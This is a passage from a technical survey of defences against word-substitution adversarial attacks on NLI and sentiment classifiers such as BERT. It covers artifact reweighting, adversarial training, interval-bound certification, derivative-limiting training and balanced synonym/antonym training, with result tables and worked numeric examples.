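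*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) keeps all the pairs but gives less weight to those that a hypothesis-only model classifies easily. That model was most confident about contradictions, at 84% on average, and relied on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". The reweighting raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 percentage points. SNLI's test set contains the same clues as its training set, so ignoring them does little to improve accuracy there.

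Another approach is to train on attacks. Hou and colleagues tested six versions of BERT that other researchers' methods had made more robust. ADA adds attack examples to the training data, and MixADA also blends training examples. The other four methods shift the embeddings during training instead of replacing words. The table gives success rates on RTE for TextGrad and for GBDA, which again had no limit on how many words it could change.

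| Training method | TextGrad | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.9% | 68.2% |
| ADA | 80.1% | 81.8% |
| MixADA | 87.0% | 75.3% |
| PGD-AT | 71.5% | 67.0% |
| FreeLB | 78.1% | 70.1% |
| InfoBERT | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| ASCC | 67.5% | 34.7% |

None of the six defenses gave clear protection against TextGrad, and its success rate was higher on four of them than on ordinary BERT. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 160 to 194 pairs, so a difference of less than about nine points could be chance. ASCC clearly protected against GBDA, perhaps because it shifts each embedding within the region spanned by the word's synonyms, which is closer to an actual word substitution. GBDA had a higher success rate than TextGrad on two of these models, although Hou and colleagues write that TextGrad had the highest rate in every setting.

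They then trained BERT on TextGrad's examples, using the film reviews in SST-2. They ran the attack for five iterations during training to save time, but for 20 iterations with up to ten restarts in the test.

| Training | Unedited reviews | Under TextGrad | Under TextFooler | Under BAE-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| With TextFooler's examples | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 19.8% |
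| With TextGrad's examples | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 41.1% |

Training on TextGrad's examples helped against all three attacks, including two that the model had not been trained on. But it also raised the error rate on unedited reviews from 6.9% to 19.6%.

Wrong labels may explain part of this drawback. Adversarial training uses the original label for every edited review, but Hou and colleagues' annotators chose that label for only 43.5% of a sample of TextGrad's successful edits. If the training examples were similar, many of them trained the model to classify negative reviews as positive or the reverse. Accuracy under attack is also scored against the original labels, so a model gets credit for keeping a label that readers would no longer choose. Some of the rise from 6.0% to 50.6% may therefore be overstability. The problem could be worse in NLI, where a single word often changes the correct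 label.

### Guarantees that cover every permitted word

Training on attack examples covers only the edits that the attack finds. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* instead trains models so that, for many inputs, no combination of permitted substitutions can change the prediction. It uses interval bound propagation, as did Huang and colleagues, to compute lower and upper bounds on each value inside the network under those substitutions.

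Suppose "couch" has the embedding (1, 0), and the permitted replacements are "sofa" at (0.9, 0.2) and "bench" at (0.5, 0.8). The first coordinate lies between 0.5 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.8. If the next layer adds the two coordinates, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.8. Repeating this for each layer gives bounds on the logits. If the lowest possible logit for the correct label is higher than the highest possible logit for any other, no permitted edit can change the prediction.

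One such calculation covers every permitted variant of a text, about 10³¹ for a typical film review in the experiments. The limits are loose because the interval includes impossible inputs, such as one with the first coordinate of "couch" and the second of "bench". In the example, the three words give sums of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, a much narrower range than 0.5 to 1.8.

Training can tighten the limits by including them in the loss:

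(1 − κ) · L + κ · U,

where L is the ordinary loss, U is the upper limit on the loss over all permitted edits, and κ sets the balance between them. Training starts with κ at zero and very small intervals, then gradually increases both. The network also learns to transform the word vectors so that each word and its replacements fit into a smaller box.

The SNLI experiments used decomposable attention (DA) and a simpler network that adds up the word vectors of each sentence. The attack could change only the hypothesis. Accuracy under attack was 41% with ordinary training, 71% when the training data included randomly edited examples, and 75% with certified training. On film reviews, the same three methods gave 8%, 35% and 75%. Random examples probably did so well on SNLI because a short hypothesis has far fewer variants than a review, so a random sample covers more of them. The 75% on SNLI was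 measured by searching for harmful edits, and the share of pairs proven to withstand every allowed edit can't be higher than that.

The usefulness of such a guarantee again depends on the lists of permitted words, which here are based on those of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. If the list for "dogs" included "puppies", a proof could guarantee overstability, meaning that the model would keep predicting entailment after an edit that makes the pair neutral.

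The method doesn't scale to BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that it gave no usable result, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. If each of twelve layers made the intervals twice as wide as necessary, the final intervals would be about 4,000 times too wide.

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit the model's derivatives instead. Their method is the forerunner of S-GBT and uses only the first of the two sums in S-GBT's bound. The growth bound matrix, M, holds upper limits on the first derivatives that apply anywhere in the range of possible inputs, so a change δ can move output i by at most

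Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|.

Replacing "couch" with "sofa" in the example changes the embedding by (−0.1, 0.2). If the row of M for the entailment logit is (0.5, 2), that logit can move by at most 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45. If the same limit holds for the other two logits, entailment's lead can shrink by at most 0.9, so a lead of 1 would be safe. Training minimises

(1 − β) · L + β · Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ,

where β sets the weight on small derivatives.

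On film reviews, this raised a recurrent network's accuracy under the PSO attack from 0.3% to 84.3%, and its accuracy on unedited reviews rose slightly, from 89.1% to 89.6%. Training took about a twelfth as long as with interval bound propagation. Bouri and Saoud call the 84.3% certified accuracy, but their table gives the same figure for accuracy under PSO. It therefore shows only that one attack failed on those reviews, which doesn't prove that every substitution would fail.

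They derived the matrix for three kinds of network, none of them a transformer, and tested it on film reviews and on questions sorted by topic. NLI would be a harder test. Making all the derivatives smaller reduces the effect of every word, including "no" and "cats". A model can still classify a film review correctly because the review usually has several words pointing to the same label, but a hypothesis often has only one word that decides the answer.

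### Resisting synonyms and still noticing antonyms

Chen and colleagues tested SAFER, a training method that randomly replaces words with close neighbours and teaches the model to give the original label anyway. It made BERT more resistant to synonyms but less responsive to antonyms. On MNLI, the effect was larger for RoBERTa than for BERT. The success rate of synonym attacks on RoBERTa fell from 30.9% to 10.0%, while that of antonym attacks rose from 55.9% to 67.2%.

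Their explanation is a mismatch between distance in embedding space and changes in the correct label. Let x be the original pair, x_s an edit that keeps the label, and x_a an edit that changes it. The trouble arises when

distance(x, x_s) > distance(x, x_a).

For example, "pooches" is rarer and more informal than "cats", so it may well lie further from "dogs" than "cats" does. If so, a model that gives the same answer for every word within a fixed distance of "dogs" can't do so for "pooches" without also doing so for "cats".

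The choice of synonyms may account for some of the effect. SAFER took its replacements from the nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of embeddings based on which words occur near each other, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8. Words with mutually exclusive meanings can pass that test, in which case the model learned to ignore the difference from its training data. Better synonym lists might weaken the trade-off.

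Chen and colleagues' other results also suggest that training a model to resist synonym attacks doesn't inevitably make it less sensitive to changes in meaning. A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training, reduced the success of synonym attacks on BERT from 36.6% to 21.7% without making antonym attacks more successful. On MNLI, SAFER also had no significant effect on how BERT handled added or removed negations.

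Their own method, balanced adversarial training, uses both kinds of edit. It makes the model's internal representation of the original pair similar to that of the synonym edit and different from that of the antonym edit. The better of their two versions adds this term to the ordinary loss:

max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a)),

where d is a distance from 0 to 1 between two representations and m is a margin, which they set to 1. If the synonym edit is at a distance of 0.2 and the antonym edit at 0.3, the term is 0.2 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.9. It reaches zero only when the synonym edit has the same representation as the original and the antonym edit is as far away as possible.

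The table gives results for BERT. Lower is better in the last four columns.

| Training | MNLI accuracy | SNLI accuracy | Synonym attack, MNLI | Synonym attack, SNLI | Antonym attack, MNLI | Antonym attack, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 90.8% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 90.0% | 10.6% | 4.2% | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 90.7% | 25.7% | 15.5% | 34.3% | 44.2% |

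Balanced training protected against both attacks better than ordinary training, with almost no effect on accuracy, unlike training on TextGrad's examples. Its gain against synonyms was less than half of SAFER's on MNLI and about half on SNLI. SAFER raised the antonym figure by only about two points on SNLI, so the trade-off there is much weaker than on MNLI.

The test favours balanced training because its synonyms and antonyms came from the same sources as those used in training. A model could learn that the pairs in WordNet's antonym list matter without learning anything about "dogs" and "cats", which aren't on it. The extra term also only separates the representations of two inputs and doesn't teach the model which label the edited pair should have. An antonym attack fails if the prediction changes at all, so a model that answers "neutral" when the correct label has become "contradiction"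 still gets credit. Pairs with human labels, such as those that crowd workers revised for Kaushik and colleagues, would reveal these mistakes.
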